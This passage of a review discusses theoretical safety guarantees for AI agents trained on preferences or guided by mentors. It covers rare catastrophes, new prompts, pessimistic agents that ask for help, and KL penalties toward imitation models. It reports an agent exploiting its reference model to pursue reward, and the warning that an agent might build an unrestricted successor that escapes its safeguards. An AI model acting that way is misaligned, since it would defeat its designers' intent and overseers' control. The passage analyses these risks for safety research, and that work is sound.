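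*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), by the same researchers, gives a reason to want a capability ceiling. It proves that, under certain conditions, pursuing a fixed and slightly wrong objective leads to catastrophe because the system is so competent. Simple or random behaviour is safe under those conditions, and limiting capability by the right amount both prevents the catastrophe and produces valuable results. A density-ratio cap is one way to limit what training does, but the developer can't tell from its formula where the danger begins.

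### Good averages and rare disasters

A lower bound on J(π) guarantees only the average value of the policy's answers. Suppose ordinary answers are worth 0.8 and one answer in 10,000 is a disaster worth 0. A system that answers a million prompts a day would cause 100 disasters daily, but they would lower the average by only 0.00008, far less than the error in any realistic bound.

The reward scale is part of the problem. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the worst disaster counts no more than a useless answer. Stretching the scale makes disasters count for more, but it also weakens the guarantee. χPO's error bound contains the factor e^(2R_max), so raising the maximum reward from 1 to 10 multiplies the bound by about 66 million, not counting any increase in V_max.

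The reason is that people choose almost unanimously when the reward gap is large, so preference data can show that they dislike an outcome without showing how much. People would choose a disaster 10 units worse than an ordinary answer about once in 22,000 comparisons, and one 1,000 units worse effectively never. Finding out which kind a disaster is would take tens of thousands of comparisons that include it.

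Overoptimization makes even rare errors in the reward dangerous. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) warn in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that results can be very bad if an agent's reward differs from what its designers want "even only rarely".

Some theorems address rare failures directly. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), each round has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the objective is the product of these probabilities rather than their average. A policy with a 99.99% chance of avoiding catastrophe in each round has only a 37% chance of avoiding it over 10,000 rounds.

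Plaut, Zhu and Russell study an agent that can ask a *mentor*, such as a human expert, what to do. They prove that, in general, any algorithm either asks constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that standard online algorithms can learn, the agent's regret and its rate of asking can both fall towards zero. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) also gives finite error bounds for an agent that imitates someone, aimed particularly at keeping unlikely events unlikely.

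### New prompts

The theorems assume that the prompts a policy receives in use come from the same distribution as the prompts in the data. Huang and colleagues, for example, use a single distribution ρ for both. But one reason people want systems that outperform them is to do tasks that nobody has attempted, and those tasks bring new prompts.

Even a change in the mix of familiar prompts can matter. Suppose hard prompts make up 1% of the training data, and a theorem shows that the learned policy is at most 0.01 worse than the best policy on average. The whole shortfall could fall on the hard prompts, making the policy 1.0 worse on them. If half the prompts in deployment are hard, the average shortfall could be 0.5.

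If a prompt could never have appeared in training, response probabilities cannot support a guarantee for it. Jiang and Xie describe coverage of states as well as actions, and the prompt is the state here, so the data fail to cover even the reference policy's own answers to the new prompt. Any guarantee has to come from an assumption about the form of the reward that links the new prompt to those in the training data.

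Suppose all the training prompts are short mathematics problems, and people compare answers that show one step of working with answers that show three. They prefer three steps 73% of the time. The developer assumes that reward rises linearly with the number of steps, so this preference rate implies that each extra step adds about 0.5 to the reward. With 10,000 comparisons, the 95% interval for the value of a step runs from about 0.48 to 0.52.

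The new prompts are research problems with answers of up to 20 steps. If reward rises in a straight line with the number of steps, a 20-step answer is better than a one-step answer by at least 9.1. But suppose the true reward rises by 0.5 per step only up to the fourth step, then falls by 0.25 per step as readers lose track of the argument. That reward function fits the training comparisons just as well, but under it the 20-step answer is 2.5 worse than the one-step answer. More comparisons on short problems would narrow the interval and make the developer more confident in the wrong conclusion.

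The problem would become clear if the developer also allowed reward to depend on the square of the number of steps, because comparing one step with three could not separate the two effects. The confidence region would then be very wide for 20-step answers, and a pessimistic method would avoid them. The developer must therefore choose between a useful bound that rests on a strong assumption and may be false, and a bound that is probably valid but too loose to be informative. The feature-level coverage conditions that Kim and colleagues use can extend to new prompts only with a similar tradeoff.

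*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) assumes instead that knowledge transfers between similar situations and becomes less reliable as they grow less similar. The agent asks for help when a situation resembles nothing it has met before. The assumption is sensible, but the guarantee weakens quickly as the number of dimensions needed to measure similarity grows. With n dimensions, the bound on average regret shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps. Over a million steps, the bound shrinks by a factor of 32 with one dimension but only by about half with ten. Measuring similarity between pieces of text probably takes far more than ten dimensions.

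### Guarantees measured against a mentor

Researchers who study agents that learn from a mentor usually guarantee that the agent will do about as well as the mentor, not that it will approach the best possible policy. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues use a "Heaven or Hell" problem to show why this choice is sensible. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent with no other information cannot tell which is which without trying one, and it cannot undo a mistake.

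Cohen and Hutter note that the only stronger kind of performance guarantee for agents in general environments requires the agent to eventually become optimal everywhere. To do so, it must try every sequence of actions, including those that destroy it, so they conclude that this guarantee rules out safe behaviour.

Their own agent is pessimistic about how the world works. It keeps a large set of possible world models and updates their probabilities as it learns. At a pessimism level of 95%, it selects the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds 95%, then scores each plan by its worst result under any of them. It chooses the plan with the highest score, but may hand control to the mentor if the mentor seems likely to do better. It always hands over control if every plan scores zero.

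Cohen and Hutter prove that this agent's value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, while the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. They also prove that, for any event in a broad class, if the event has never happened before, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't be the first to cause it. The proof uses a model identical to the real world except that reward is zero forever once the event occurs. No past observation can count against this model, because the event hasn't occurred yet, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent continues to consider it. The designers don't have to define the disaster they want to avoid, or even be able to recognize it.

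None of this limits the agent to the mentor's level. In one example, the mentor tosses a coin and earns 1 for heads and 0.5 for tails, an average of 0.75. In the long run, the agent chooses heads more than half the time at any level of pessimism. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) likewise describes mentors who may be far from optimal and whom an agent could learn to outperform.

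The case for large gains on complex tasks is informal. Cohen and Hutter ask how often people fail to exploit patterns that are 99% likely to be real given their observations, and hesitantly answer "very often". That seems plausible, but they don't prove it, and their theorems don't show how long the agent takes to reach the mentor's level.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) bounds the number of steps on which its agent falls noticeably short of its best mentor. Over T steps, the bound grows roughly like T^(2/3), which is about 10,000 steps in a million if we ignore constants. But the constants are large. The agent's true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its model of the world allows for rewards as low as −L, and the bound grows at least with the square of L. The agent hands control to a mentor whenever its predicted value drops to −1. If L is 999, a 0.2% chance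 of receiving −L forever is enough to trigger this.

A larger L protects against more kinds of event. The agent will never be the first to cause an event if L is at least 2^(K + C), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognizes the event and C is a constant. Guarding against events that take ten more bits to describe therefore requires an L about 1,000 times larger.

Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that this protection is too conservative for some purposes, because it treats good and bad novelty alike. If an outcome requires superhuman performance that no mentor can achieve, the agent cannot achieve it either. The first computer-checked proof of an open conjecture could be such an outcome, because a fairly short program can recognize it. Pessimism therefore limits what the agent can do, but only for new events that are simple enough to describe, and the agent may still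 become better at familiar things. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using more capable or adventurous mentors, if formal verification can establish that those mentors are safe.

The guarantee can also be too weak. It assumes that the mentors never cause the disaster, even when they take over partway through something another policy started. Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that the agent might create a successor without the same restrictions, which a mentor may be unable to stop. Neither agent is practical yet, because the newer one isn't computable and the older one is tractable only with very simple world models.

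Still, a mentor has an easier job than a preference labeller. Ebtekar and Cohen require the mentor only to know a safe action, not to recognize every dangerous one. Someone who cannot tell which of two complex plans is better may still know that doing nothing for now is safe. But the agent has to be able to ask the mentor during use, which a fixed set of comparisons doesn't allow.

Language model developers use a substitute that needs less computation, the KL penalty, with a model that imitates people as the reference policy. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues show that a policy can stay close to the imitator without staying close to people. Suppose a person would never take a certain action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 0.5% because the data don't rule it out. A policy that matches the imitator exactly has a KL divergence of zero from the imitator but an infinite one from the person.

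The gap matters most in new situations. An ideal Bayesian imitator has to leave some probability on simple behaviours that it has never seen the person avoid in that situation, and collecting as much reward as possible can be a simple behaviour. If it takes 100 bits to describe "after this event, pursue nearly maximal reward", a policy can do so with a total KL divergence of at most about 69 nats over its lifetime. That is within the range Bai and colleagues reported for their assistants, and extra human data raises the bound extremely slowly. An agent the researchers trained with a KL penalty towards a real language model, Mixtral, exploited the probability that the model leaves on simple behaviour. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic. They propose replacing the imitator with one that asks for help when it is uncertain, though this remedy is so far only theoretical.

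The problem they identify comes from optimizing a reward on top of imitation. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) defends imitation itself, rebutting six arguments that a sufficiently advanced system trained to imitate people would threaten human extinction. These positions are compatible because a model that only imitates people may be safe but become unsafe when developers train it to earn more reward than people would.
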